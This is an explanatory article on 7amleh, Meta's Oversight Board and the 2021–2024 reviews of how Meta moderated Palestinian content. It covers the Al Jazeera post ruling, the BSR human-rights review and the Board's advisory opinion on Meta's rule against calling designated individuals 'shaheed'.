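# 7amleh, Meta's Oversight Board and the rule on the word "shaheed"

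## 7amleh, the Oversight Board and Meta's old rule on "shaheed"

7amleh, the Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is a Palestinian non-profit that campaigns for Palestinians' rights online. Much of its work concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because 7amleh holds that Meta removes far too much of what Palestinians post there. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions on posts, has examined parts of the same problem. In 2021 it ruled on a post that shared an Al Jazeera report. In March 2024 it advised Meta to stop removing posts merely because they called someone on Meta's list of dangerous people "shaheed". The Arabic word is an honorific for the dead, usually translated into English as "martyr", and Meta based its rule on that translation.

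Three social entrepreneurs, Nadim Nashif, Laura Samara and Manar Ya'aqub, founded 7amleh in 2013, according to the European Endowment for Democracy, a grant-maker that has supported it. The name is Arabic for "campaign" and is pronounced "hamleh"; the 7 stands for an h sound that the Latin alphabet lacks. Nashif is still its executive director. The organisation does research, trains activists and civil-society groups in digital security, and lobbies governments and companies. Its *About Us* page discloses, as Israeli law requires of such groups, that most of its money comes from "foreign governmental entities".

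7amleh records removed posts through 7or, an online observatory that it opened in November 2021 with a grant from the Endowment. According to 7amleh's *We monitor, document, follow up*, a user reports what happened, staff check the report and ask for any missing information, and 7amleh then takes the case to the company and tells the user the outcome. At the launch, 7amleh (2021) described itself as a "trusted partner" of many social media companies. Qadi (2026), in *Hashtag Palestine 2025*, counted 3,452 violations for 2025 across all platforms, most of them reports of harmful content such as hate speech and incitement. Only 538 were censorship cases, including 167 removed posts and 158 suspended accounts, and 7amleh took 295 of the 538 to the companies. These are complaints that people chose to send in. They are good evidence of what happens to users but not of how often it happens, since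 nobody knows how many similar posts stayed up or how many removals went unreported.

### How the Oversight Board works

Meta pays for the Board through a trust. It announced $130 million in 2019 and later promised another $150 million. The Oversight Board stated that Meta cannot take back the $150 million and that the trust can spend it only on the Board. The trust owns a separate company that hires the staff and holds the members' contracts. In May 2026, Board co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would make a further payment to cover operations through 2028. Social Media Today, citing Reuters, reported that the payment was $13 million and that Meta had first considered abandoning the project. Meta cannot take back the money already in the trust, but it appoints the trustees and decides whether to add more.

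A case usually starts when a user disagrees with Meta's decision to take down the user's own post or leave up somebody else's. The Oversight Board hears only users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals, under its bylaws of June 2025 (Oversight Board, 2025). Meta then issues a reference number, which the user submits on the Board's website (Meta, *Further asked questions*). Facebook (2020), as Meta was then called, gave users 15 days to do this when it first described the procedure. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult.

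A committee of Board members chooses which appeals to hear, normally within 90 days, and looks for cases that are widely important or useful as precedent. Each standard case goes to a panel of five, including at least one member from the region the post mainly affects. The panel reads the user's statement, Meta's history of the case and Meta's reasons, and may consult outside experts. The whole Board reviews the panel's draft and can, by majority vote, send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to publish its decision within 90 days of announcing that it has taken the case.

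Outsiders take part in the Board's cases mainly through public comments. After the Board picks a case, it posts a description and invites submissions from any person or organisation. According to an early Oversight Board background paper, they have two weeks to respond. A panel may also ask advocacy groups for briefs. An organisation like 7amleh can therefore submit evidence and arguments in a case that somebody else brought, but only Board members vote.

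The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta. In January 2020, the company committed to carrying out these decisions within seven days and assessing whether it could treat identical posts the same way, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook proposes bylaws for Oversight Board's operations & procedures*. Meta may decline the Board's policy recommendations.

Meta can also ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, which gives advice on a general policy and doesn't decide whether to restore or remove an individual post. The 2024 opinion on "shaheed" was one of these. When it accepted that request, the Oversight Board (2023) explained that public comments could run to six pages and that the full Board would vote on the text. Meta would then have 60 days to reply in public, and would have to put the recommendations through its own policy process but would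 not have to adopt them.

### The list of dangerous people and the ban on praise

Meta moderated the word "shaheed" under its Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy (called Dangerous Individuals and Organizations in 2021). The policy bans from Meta's platforms groups and people that proclaim a violent mission or engage in violence, and it limits what everyone else may post about them. Meta keeps a list of those it has designated, sorted into tiers. Tier 1, for those it considers most dangerous, includes terrorist organisations such as Hamas, hate and criminal organisations, and the perpetrators of attacks that Meta has itself designated.

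Meta does not publish the list. A user can reconstruct some of it, because Meta draws in part on three public United States government lists, which cover foreign terrorist organisations, "specially designated global terrorists" and major drug traffickers. Meta's own list is at least as long as those. *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, the Oversight Board's opinion of March 2024, gives the fullest public account of the list. Meta let the Board study the Tier 1 names for the opinion. It told the Board that it had designated fewer than 1,000 entities in 2022, with criminal groups the largest category and terrorist groups close behind, and that it had used its delisting procedure fewer than ten times that year. Meta says that publishing the list could weaken enforcement and endanger its staff, and it points out that some groups have sued after learning that they were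 on it. Because the list is secret, users may have no way of knowing whether the rule applies to a dead politician or fighter they are writing about.

Until December 2023, Meta prohibited "praise, substantive support, or representation" of anyone it had designated. It regarded praise as the least serious of the three and defined it broadly. Praise included speaking positively about a designated person, giving him "a sense of achievement", justifying his violent conduct or aligning oneself with his ideology.

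The policy made exceptions for users who mentioned designated people to report on them, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, provided that the purpose was clear. If it was unclear, Meta removed the post by default. A removal under this policy also brought a severe strike, which leads sooner than an ordinary strike to limits on what the user can do, then to suspension or permanent loss of the account. In its request to the Board, Meta (2023) acknowledged that Facebook Pages reach those penalties at lower thresholds than personal profiles do, and that news outlets might be penalized more often for that reason.

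### What "shaheed" means

The Arabic word "shaheed" can mean "to bear witness" or "to testify". People also use it as an honorific for those who die performing a religious duty, soldiers who die for their country, victims of accidents or natural disasters, and civilians killed in war. Palestinians in Gaza use it for relatives killed in the Israeli military campaign that began in October 2023. In a comment to the Board, the New Zealand government used the plural, "shuhada", for the worshippers a terrorist murdered in the Christchurch shooting. "Shaheed" is also an ordinary first name and, in some regions, a surname.

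Many other languages have borrowed the word, and its connotations vary from place to place. Meta's researchers found that journalists in Pakistan use it for designated individuals whose violent ideology they do not share. People may use the word by convention, as English speakers use "the late", although "shaheed" generally conveys more honour.

Extremists also use "shaheed" to glorify people who died while killing others, which is the use Meta feared. In its request, Meta cited the prosecution of Asher Abid Khan, who pleaded guilty in the United States to providing material support to the Islamic State. According to the government's complaint, Khan had written in Facebook messages that he wanted to travel to Iraq and die "a shaheed". A reader cannot tell from the word alone, and often cannot tell from the rest of the post, which sense the writer has in mind.

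### How the old rule worked

Meta presumed that "shaheed", in all its grammatical forms, meant "martyr" in every context. It reasoned that in English a martyr is someone who suffered or died for a justified cause, so calling a terrorist a martyr is praise. Its published standards gave the example "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr", referring to the man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Meta therefore treated any post that called a designated individual "shaheed" as praise and removed it.

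Reporters and critics could ordinarily rely on the policy's exceptions, but these did not cover praise. Because Meta had decided that "shaheed" was always praise, it removed posts that used the word for a designated individual even when the context was neutral or hostile. The only allowance Meta made for the press was that outlets could quote someone else who used the word. If an outlet used it for a designated individual in its own voice, Meta removed the report and added a strike.

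Users had little chance of discovering any of this. The only public sign of the rule was that Meta translated "martyr" in the McVeigh example as "shaheed" in the Arabic version of its standards. Meta did not explain in the standards that the exceptions were unavailable.

The ban did not cover every use of the word, however. Meta's web page *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), where "PAO" stands for "policy advisory opinion", states that the company did not remove "shaheed" on its own or when it referred to people who were not designated. A mother in Gaza who called her dead child "shaheed" broke no rule. A post risked removal if the dead person was on the list, or if a moderator or an automated system wrongly treated him as listed.

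The Board's opinion gives several examples of how far the rule reached. Meta would remove a government press release that announced the death of a designated individual and put the customary honorific before his name. It would also remove a human rights worker's account of the state's summary execution of such a man if the account called him "shaheed" and condemned the government's counterterrorism policy. It would even remove a resident's complaint about the condition of a local road if the road was named after a designated individual and the complaint gave that name with "shaheed" in front of it.

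In the Board's last example, a family member calls a relative killed in a terrorist attack "shaheed" and condemns the attackers by name. The rule allowed this post because the relative is not designated. But the attackers are, and a moderator used to treating "shaheed" alongside a designated person's name as a violation could easily remove the post. That would be the moderator's mistake, whereas in the road example the moderator would be correctly applying a rule that was too broad. Both would be over-enforcement, the removal of posts that do none of the harm a rule exists to prevent.

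It is difficult to say how much over-enforcement there was. Meta told the Board it estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms. Meta explained in a footnote to the same document that it had run no statistical analysis and was relying on the impressions of its policy experts and content reviewers. In its March 2023 announcement, the Board stated the claim once as fact and once as Meta's estimate. Meta had firmer evidence for a narrower claim. It analysed content reviewed between 18 November 2021 and 18 January 2022 and found that "shaheed" was the largest single category of removals under the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy. It did not publish totals or estimate what share of the removed posts had praised anybody. It conceded only that it "may be over-enforcing on significant amounts of speech", particularly among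 Arabic speakers.

Meta had known of the problem since at least the spring of 2020, when it opened an internal review of the rule. It read the outside research and consulted 44 stakeholders, including linguists, scholars of Islam, counterterrorism experts, journalism professionals and digital rights organisations. The experts told Meta that people generally think well of someone they call "shaheed", but that in some settings the word no longer implies praise. They disagreed on whether using it for designated individuals leads to offline harm. Meta acknowledged that it had no concrete data linking such speech to real-world violence.

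Meta kept the old rule largely because anything subtler would be difficult to enforce. Under that rule, a moderator had to establish only that a post contained the word and that the word referred to somebody on the list. Under a rule based on the writer's purpose, moderators would have to judge each post individually, across an enormous volume of posts, and Meta argued that even a person reading the whole post often could not tell what the writer intended. The review produced two alternatives that Meta thought it could operate at scale, but it saw considerable drawbacks in both, the stakeholders did not agree on which was better, and Meta adopted neither. It continued to remove the posts and issue severe strikes for them. On 8 February 2023, nearly three years after the review began, it referred the question to the Oversight Board.

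## The Al Jazeera post case and the review that followed, 2021–2022

Before Meta asked for advice on "shaheed", the Board had taken up Palestinian complaints once, in a case about a news report that a Facebook user shared in May 2021. The post did not contain the word "shaheed", but the Board's ruling led to an outside review of how Meta moderates Arabic and Hebrew, and 7amleh was among those who commented.

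### The post and its removal

*Shared Al Jazeera post*, the Oversight Board's decision, traced that month's fighting to a dispute over the planned expulsion of four Palestinian families from homes in Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. On 10 May, Israeli forces raided the Al-Aqsa Mosque and injured hundreds of worshippers. The Al-Qassam Brigades, the military wing of Hamas, gave Israel until 6 p.m. to withdraw its soldiers from the mosque and from Sheikh Jarrah. After the deadline, the Brigades and other groups in Gaza fired rockets at Jerusalem, and eleven days of armed conflict followed.

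Al Jazeera's Arabic page reported the ultimatum with a photograph of two masked men and the words of the Brigades' spokesman, Abu Ubaida. A user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers shared the report and added one word, "Ooh". Meta, then called Facebook, had both the Brigades and Abu Ubaida on its list of dangerous organisations and people.

Another user in Egypt reported the post the same day, choosing "terrorism" from Facebook's menu of reasons. An Arabic-speaking moderator in North Africa removed it. The user who had shared the post appealed, and a routing error sent the appeal to a reviewer in Southeast Asia who did not speak Arabic and had to rely on an automated translation. That reviewer also found a violation. Meta made the account read-only for three days and barred the user from livestreaming and advertising for 30 days.

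Al Jazeera's original post stayed up throughout. Meta gave Al Jazeera's page an extra layer of review, called cross-check, to reduce mistakes in moderating some high-profile accounts, but did not extend it to ordinary users who shared the page's posts.

The user then appealed to the Oversight Board. According to the Board's *Announcement of Case*, when the Board asked Meta to confirm that the post was eligible for review, Meta called the removal an enforcement error and restored the post. The Board kept the case because of the wider questions it raised, and then took public comments until 14 July 2021.

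### 7amleh's comment and its figures

The Board received 26 comments, 15 of them from the United States and Canada and only three from the Middle East and North Africa. It published 18 of them in its *Public Comment Appendix for 2021-009-FB-UA*. Nadim Nashif signed 7amleh's comment, number PC-10169.

7amleh asked the Board to uphold the restoration, citing the user's freedom of expression and right of access to information. Nashif argued that Palestinians use Facebook to follow events and judge how dangerous their surroundings are. He added that people need to share what political leaders say, including statements like this one, to hold those leaders accountable. He wrote that during May 7amleh had documented hundreds of takedowns of content that broke no rule and had passed them to Meta. In his view, Meta's policies had "disproportionately silenced Palestinians" over a decade, and many users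 had come to believe that the company was biased.

The printed comment makes no other request. It does not mention "shaheed", an audit or Israeli government requests. (7amleh also supplied an attachment, which the Board did not print in the appendix.)

Access Now, an international digital rights group, gave the figures behind "hundreds" in a different comment. It credited 7amleh with documenting 250 cases of restricted or removed content on Instagram and 179 on Facebook between 6 and 19 May. The Independent reported a total of 500 cases, which 7amleh had collected through an online form that it circulated with partners such as Jewish Voice for Peace. These cases included suspended accounts and reduced visibility as well as removed posts.

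Like the complaints that 7amleh later collected, these cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate. They establish that the problem was common enough for hundreds of people to report it within two weeks, and investigators can check the individual posts. But they cannot show that Palestinians fared worse than Israelis, since 7amleh and its partners were not collecting complaints from a matching group of Israeli users. Some reports may also have had an innocent cause, because a fault on 5 and 6 May stopped Instagram users worldwide from resharing posts in their stories.

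The results of 7amleh's challenges provide one partial check on the figures. In The New Arab's *Facebook is not doing enough against anti-Palestinian hate* (2021), Nashif wrote that 7amleh had contested removals on the two platforms and that 20% of the content was restored. Those reversals are good evidence of mistakes. The other 80% are harder to interpret because Meta may have been right about them or may never have reviewed them properly. Nashif also acknowledged that users had reported the removals themselves, and thought the real totals were probably much higher.

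7amleh was also complaining that Meta removed too little. In the same article, Nashif cited 7amleh's count of 183,000 instances of hate speech against Palestinians, alongside 1.09 million comments about Palestine on social media in the same two weeks.

### What the other commenters wanted

Mnemonic, which archives digital evidence of human rights abuses, asked for much more than 7amleh did. Its representative Dia Kayyali urged the Board to recommend "a full, independent, public audit" of moderation concerning Palestine. Kayyali also pointed to Hebrew posts that repeated the Brigades' warning with similar pictures. These posts were still online, although nothing marked them as coming from news agencies.

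The objection about "shaheed" came from Access Now, whose policy expert Marwa Fatafta said Meta had an undisclosed rule that treated a widely held religious belief as praise for terrorism. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, wanted Meta to publish its list of dangerous groups and doubted that United States law required the company to remove posts like this one.

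Four of the published comments opposed the post. One commenter called it a clear threat and misinformation aimed at Israeli Jews. An anonymous professor argued that a bare threat contributes nothing to debate, that Hamas is not a vulnerable group, and that Meta should also take down Al Jazeera's original post. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that publicising the threat might save lives by warning people of an attack.

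The former Facebook moderator Chris Gray doubted Meta's explanation. Two reviewers had reached the same conclusion about the post, so Gray thought they might have applied their instructions correctly. He suspected that Meta was blaming badly paid contractors for a fault in its instructions. He asked the Board to speak to the contractors in private.

### The ruling of September 2021

On 14 September the Board agreed that Meta had been right to restore the post. Its ruling partly supported Gray's suspicion. Meta could not explain the two reviewers' decisions, because it did not require moderators to record their reasons. But the Board found their mistake understandable. Meta's policy treated sharing a designated group's official communications as "substantive support" unless an exception applied. Before 22 June 2021, moderators treated a quotation from a designated person as support unless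 the user made some other purpose explicit, and "Ooh" did little to explain the user's purpose. Under the June revision, Meta "may" remove a post whose purpose is unclear, which gave moderators more discretion to leave it up.

The Board reached its decision because the user had republished a legitimate outlet's report on an urgent public question. It held that individuals have as much right to repost news as news organisations have to publish it. The Board's language experts confirmed that "Ooh" could be a neutral exclamation.

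The Board then applied the test in international human rights law for restrictions on speech, which requires a clear rule, a legitimate aim, and a necessary and proportionate restriction. It accepted the aim of preventing violence but found that Meta had not explained how users could make their intentions clear. It also found the removal unnecessary, because Al Jazeera's report was still on Facebook and other outlets had carried the threat, so deleting one user's copy did little to reduce any fear the Brigades hoped to cause. Some members were uneasy that Al Jazeera had given the threat almost no context and might have served as a conduit for it.

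The Board also asked how many removal requests Israel had made during the conflict, officially or unofficially, and how many Meta had granted. Meta replied that it had received no valid legal request about this user's post and declined to answer the rest. Its reply left open whether Israeli officials had made informal requests, which was the critics' concern. Access Now's comment had cited figures from the Israeli Justice Ministry's Cyber Unit, which asks platforms to take down posts. In the first ten days of May, the unit asked social media companies to remove more than 1,010 items, over half of them from Facebook, which took down 48%.

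The Board made four recommendations, and Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a case related to an Al Jazeera post* (2021) includes the company's reply to each, dated 14 October:

1. Add criteria and examples to the public policy to explain the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta promised examples in its moderators' internal guidance, but would only explore publishing them.
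2. Translate changes to the rules quickly. The June revision had been available only in US English for nearly two months. Meta said translations usually took four to six weeks and that it would look for ways to speed them up.
3. Have an independent body, associated with neither side of the conflict, examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and publish the result. The Board wanted the examination to cover incitement against any target as well as the treatment of Palestinian posts. Meta accepted this in full.
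4. Create a transparent process for government requests and report what Meta does with them. Meta agreed in part, because it could not identify officials who reported posts through the same menu as everybody else.

7amleh's *The Oversight Board's decision on Palestine is a step in the right direction* (2021), a joint statement with eight other organisations, welcomed the ruling ten days later. It called for a full, independent and public audit, and for disclosure of Israeli requests, error rates for automated moderation and the list of dangerous organisations. Kayyali told SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group that also signed, that civil society had long demanded an audit. So 7amleh supported an audit, but in the published comments only Mnemonic had proposed one to the Board.

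### The BSR review

Meta gave the review to Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy and network of companies. What prompted the review is disputed. Nashif (2022), in *Meta and human rights in Palestine*, wrote that Meta responded only after the Board's recommendation. Meta (2022), in its reply to BSR's findings, said that planning had begun before the ruling. Nashif's account is wrong on at least one point. He wrote that Meta adopted a human rights policy after the recommendation, but Meta had announced that policy in March 2021.

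BSR conducted the review from September 2021 to April 2022. Meta had promised to publish the results in the first quarter of 2022, and that August Mona Shtaya of 7amleh complained that the company had postponed them twice. The results appeared on 22 September in Arabic, English and Hebrew, in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022).

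BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. It also studied internal data on Arabic and Hebrew moderation, along with individual removals and account restrictions. BSR warned that there was no "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed, because nobody had measured how much rule-breaking content there was in Israel or Palestine. It added that the data was not good enough to publish in detail and that readers should not regard the work as an audit, which Mnemonic and, later, 7amleh had asked for.

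BSR found that Meta wrongly removed posts and missed violations in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and its systems flagged possible violations in Arabic at much higher rates. This was partly because Meta had a classifier (a machine-learning model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule) for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR concluded that Meta missed more violations in Hebrew because it lacked a Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors just before the fighting. BSR also noted that Meta wrongly removed posts by Israelis and overlooked incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

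The Arabic classifiers probably worked less well on Palestinian dialect than on others. Meta trained them on human reviewers' decisions, including any mistakes reviewers made because they misunderstood the dialect. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to Arabic-speaking reviewers from other regions. At the height of the crisis, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers.

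In the clearest failure, a contractor's employee copied terms from a United States Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to one of the holiest sites in Islam. Strikes from wrongful removals also stayed on a user's account if the user did not appeal.

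BSR found no evidence of deliberate unequal treatment, but it did find several instances of policies that looked neutral but affected some people differently. Because Hamas governed Gaza and Meta's rules had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government, Palestinians could break the rules with the kind of political remarks that Israelis were free to make.

The comparison between Arabic and Hebrew is weaker than it may sound, because BSR adjusted for the number of speakers of each language but had no data on how often each group broke the rules. If a larger share of Arabic posts mentioned listed organisations, Arabic users would have more posts wrongly removed per person even if moderators were equally accurate in both languages. The findings about the missing Hebrew classifier and the #AlAqsa error are more secure because they do not depend on that comparison.

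In one of its 21 recommendations, BSR advised Meta to consider limiting its policy to "support" and "representation". This would have ended the ban on praise, on which the rule about "shaheed" depended. Meta said it had begun reviewing its definitions. It committed to implementing ten recommendations and parts of four more, said it would study six, and declined one, which was to fund public research on counterterrorism law and social media. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier and tightened control of its block lists. Meta stated in a footnote that publishing its response did not mean it agreed with BSR's findings.

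In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, including a system launched in November 2024 that sends Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect. It had abandoned the recommendations to explain strikes in more detail and to track hate speech by target. It was still working on figures for government requests, which it had first promised in 2021.

### 7amleh's response to the findings

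7amleh treated the report as confirmation of what it had documented for years, but disagreed with BSR about intent. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2022) published on 27 September, 7amleh and dozens of other organisations argued that the bias had become intentional because Meta had known about it and failed to correct it. The disagreement is largely about what "intentional" means. BSR asked whether anybody at Meta had set out to treat people differently, while the signatories held the company responsible for a result it had been warned about. They offered no evidence of the intent BSR had looked for.

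The signatories also thought BSR had underestimated the Israeli government's role. They said the Cyber Unit sent Meta tens of thousands of requests a year and that Meta had historically complied with about 90% of them. Without Meta's own figures, there is no way to know how many of the posts in those requests broke its rules anyway.

In October 2022, 7amleh and its partners began a campaign for Meta to carry out the recommendations on a public timetable. They also wanted stricter moderation in some areas, asking Meta to create a lexicon of Hebrew hate speech and add more Israeli extremist armed groups to its list (7amleh, *Civil society organizations launch a campaign to call on META to stop*, 2022). A year later, 7amleh (2023) welcomed the new classifiers but asked for data on how well the Hebrew one worked, and objected that Meta had closed some recommendations too early.

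### NGO Monitor's charge of undue influence

NGO Monitor, an Israeli organisation that investigates and criticises advocacy groups, thought 7amleh had far too much influence. In *The Influence of Political Advocacy NGOs on Meta’s Human Rights Content Moderation* (2023), it argued that a campaign led by 7amleh and Human Rights Watch had shaped both the Board's decision and BSR's report. It accused 7amleh of defending posts that celebrated attacks on Israelis and urged Meta to stop working with 7amleh.

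Part of this is correct. Three groups sent the Board comments with almost identical passages, and two other commenters cited 7amleh. Shtaya acknowledged at a webinar in November 2022 that 7amleh had spoken to BSR during the review. Two senior human rights staff at Meta had worked for Human Rights Watch. NGO Monitor also objected that a Board member, Tawakkol Karman, had publicly supported the Palestinian struggle during the fighting. The Board does not disclose who sits on a panel or whether anyone stood aside, so outsiders cannot settle that complaint.

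The comments offer little evidence that 7amleh steered the ruling. 7amleh's printed comment asked the Board only to endorse something Meta had already done. The recommendation for a review resembles Mnemonic's request, and Mnemonic may well have influenced it, but the Board widened the inquiry to include incitement against Israelis. The Board did not take up Access Now's criticism of the "shaheed" rule or York's call to publish the list. The commenters who wanted the post removed had the same opportunity to persuade the Board.

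The charge against BSR is stronger, because BSR did not name the people it interviewed and readers cannot judge whether it heard enough from Israelis. NGO Monitor also noted that BSR did not describe Arab mobs' attacks on Jews inside Israel. Contrary to NGO Monitor's complaint, BSR did mention the rockets, referring to "indiscriminate rocket attacks by Hamas on Israel". BSR also cited three organisations that monitor antisemitism and recommended that Meta track antisemitic posts.

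The findings most useful to 7amleh came largely from Meta's staff and internal records, not from Palestinian campaigners. These included the lack of a Hebrew classifier, the shortage of reviewers and the mistake over #AlAqsa. Some other points relied on outside testimony, such as the reports that right-wing Israelis used WhatsApp to organise attacks. On the question that mattered most to 7amleh, BSR found no evidence that Meta had discriminated deliberately.

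## How the Board reached its opinion on "shaheed", 2023–2024

In its request of February 2023, Meta offered the Board three ways to treat posts that called a designated individual "shaheed":

- **Option one:** continue to remove all of them.
- **Option two:** allow a post only if it had a purpose the policy already permitted, such as news reporting, academic debate or condemnation, and contained no further praise or support and no "signal of violence".
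- **Option three:** remove a post only if it contained further praise or support, or a signal of violence. The user would not need a permitted purpose.

Meta took its signals of violence from the guidance that moderators used for a different policy, on violence and incitement. There were six:

1. a picture of a weapon;
2. a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call for others to do so;
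3. military language;
4. a reference to arson, looting or other destruction of property;
5. a reference to a known real-world incident of violence;
6. a statement that threatens, supports or calls for violence against people.

Meta expected option three to remove the fewest posts. It also expected this option to be easier to run than option two, which would require moderators and classifiers to recognise permitted purposes, which was already difficult. But it warned that option three might leave up posts meant to legitimise terrorist attacks, and that victims of terrorism might object to any relaxation. In a footnote, it mentioned a milder change that would have protected people's accounts, which was to keep removing the posts but give ordinary strikes for them.

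The Board sent Meta 41 written questions, and Meta answered all but one in full. The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and it delayed publication to check whether its advice would hold up in the war that followed.

On 29 December 2023, while the Board was still working, Meta rewrote the policy, replacing the ban on praise with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references". Glorification means justifying a designated person's violence or celebrating it as an achievement. An unclear reference is a mention of a designated person in a post that does not make the poster's intent clear. Meta told the Board that it was removing "shaheed" as before, but it had deleted the Timothy McVeigh example, the only public clue to the rule.

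### What the Board changed in option three

The Oversight Board published its opinion on 26 March 2024 and based its proposal on option three. Under the proposal, Meta would stop treating "shaheed" as a violation in itself. It would remove a post that uses the word for a designated individual only if the post contains a signal of violence or otherwise breaks Meta's rules.

The Board accepted only three signals. It kept a picture of a weapon and a statement about using or carrying one, because either makes it more likely that the user is honouring the dead person for his violence. It thought the third, "known real-world incidents of violence", was far too broad because it covers much violence unconnected to anyone on Meta's list. It narrowed this signal to events that Meta has designated, such as terrorist attacks and hate crimes.

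The Board dropped military language and destruction of property as too imprecise. It dropped statements supporting violence against people because Meta's policy on violence and incitement already prohibits them. The Board also objected to borrowing the whole set of signals. In its public standards, Meta uses such signals to spot a temporary risk at a particular place, such as a polling station or a protest. The Board did not think that every post worldwide calling a dead man "shaheed" carried a comparable danger.

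The Board then restored the policy exceptions, which option three left out. News outlets that report the death of a designated individual often show him with a weapon or the destruction he caused, and under option three Meta would have removed those reports. Under the Board's rule, a signal of violence counts against a post, but the post can stay up if the user is clearly reporting on, neutrally discussing or condemning the person.

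Like option two, the Board's rule can require moderators to consider a post's purpose, but only after they find a signal or another violation. Option two would have required them to identify a permitted purpose in every post that called a designated individual "shaheed". Meta told the Board that this would take much more human review and produce substantially more mistakes. The Board acknowledged that its own rule was still more complicated than option three.

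### Three posts under four rules

One of the Board's examples is a complaint about a road whose name includes "shaheed". In a second, hypothetical case, a news outlet reports the death of a designated individual, calls him "shaheed" in its own voice and prints a photograph of him with a rifle. In a third, also hypothetical, a user posts only a designated individual's name and the word "shaheed".

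| Post | Old rule | Option two | Option three | Board's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road complaint | Remove | Uncertain | Keep | Keep |
| News report with armed man | Remove | Remove | Remove | Keep, if the purpose is clear |
| Bare tribute | Remove | Remove | Uncertain | Uncertain |

It is unclear whether option two would allow the road complaint, which is not journalism, scholarship or condemnation. A moderator could reasonably allow it, because Meta included "factual statements" among the permitted contexts. Under option three and the Board's rule, moderators would not need to decide whether the complaint fits a permitted context, because it contains no praise and no signal of violence.

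The Board's rule makes the clearest difference for news reports. Meta conceded that even option two, which it designed partly to help journalists, could remove reports that showed weapons or armed personnel.

It is harder to tell whether a bare tribute would stay up. Meta gave a similar post as an example of what it would remove under option two, and its description of option three suggests that the tribute would stay up. But the Oversight Board understood that under every option Meta would continue to remove mentions of designated people when the user's intent was unclear. The Board left that practice in place and ruled out only removals based on "shaheed" alone. It also noted that Meta would remove a photograph of a designated individual posted without comment. If a name or face by itself is an unclear reference, adding an honorific hardly makes the intent clearer, so Meta could remove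 many short tributes under the new rule by citing unclear intent instead of the word "shaheed".

### Comments and roundtables

The Board received 101 public comments that met its terms. Of these, 72 came from the United States and Canada, 15 from the Middle East and North Africa, and only one from Central and South Asia, although "shaheed" is in everyday use in Pakistan.

Some commenters wanted to go further than any of Meta's options. Members of the Integrity Institute, a professional association for people who work on online safety, asked Meta to stop using the word as a moderation signal altogether (Ahmad, Allen and colleagues, 2023, *Comment on Meta's Approach to the Term "Shaheed"*). They expected automated systems to learn to over-enforce. A classifier trained on past decisions in which "shaheed" often led to removal may treat the word, or a common name that happens to be on the list,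 as evidence of a violation. Moderators who cannot tell whether a name belongs to a listed person would be likely to over-enforce too.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law were closer to the Board's eventual position. Moussa explained on the Foundation's website that they wanted Meta to remove the word only when it appeared alongside praise, support or a signal of violence, and never to leave removal to automated tools. Moussa called this the second option, but the description fits the third.

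The Board also held five roundtables. Three were regional, covering Southwest Asia and North Africa, Sub-Saharan Africa, and Southeast Asia. Of the other two, one dealt with automation and the other with counterterrorism and human rights. Many participants, including counterterrorism experts, thought the old rule was biased. Some worried that if Meta did not moderate the word at all, designated groups would seem normal and could recruit more easily.

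David Litman of CAMERA, an American group that criticises media coverage of Israel, objected to how the Board ran these roundtables. His paper *The problem with Meta's Oversight Board* says that the Board disclosed them only after it had decided, that its staff chose the guests without a set procedure, and that they invited just one civil society organisation to the session on counterterrorism. CAMERA's Arabic branch had submitted a comment but heard nothing about the regional session. Litman also pointed out that Nighat Dad, a Board member, runs the Digital Rights Foundation, whose comment the Board cited several times.

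The complaint about selection is fair, since outsiders cannot check whether the discussions were balanced. Litman's objection that the regional sessions focused on places with large Muslim populations is weaker, because people use the word most there. Opponents of a change did write to the Board, which cited CAMERA and three other organisations that feared more terrorist propaganda or more violence against Jews.

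### What the study of 12,000 posts can show

After 7 October, the Board commissioned research into how people used "shaheed" during the war. The researchers reviewed more than 12,000 public posts and found two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza. People mourned relatives or showed wounded children and the aftermath of airstrikes, without mentioning any designated organisation or individual.

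The researchers could see only what was still online. Meta was removing posts that called Hamas members "shaheed", so the posts most likely to support Hamas were the most likely to be missing. The posts they did see rarely mentioned anybody on Meta's list, so the old rule already allowed most of them. The study is good evidence that most ordinary use of the word was harmless, and therefore that a moderator or classifier that reacted to the word would make many mistakes. It cannot show how many of the posts Meta banned praised violence.

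The Oversight Board recognised the gap and asked Meta, which could see the removed posts. Meta replied that people were using and understanding the word much as they had before the attacks. That answer compares the two periods but gives little indication of how much of the removed material was harmful in either.

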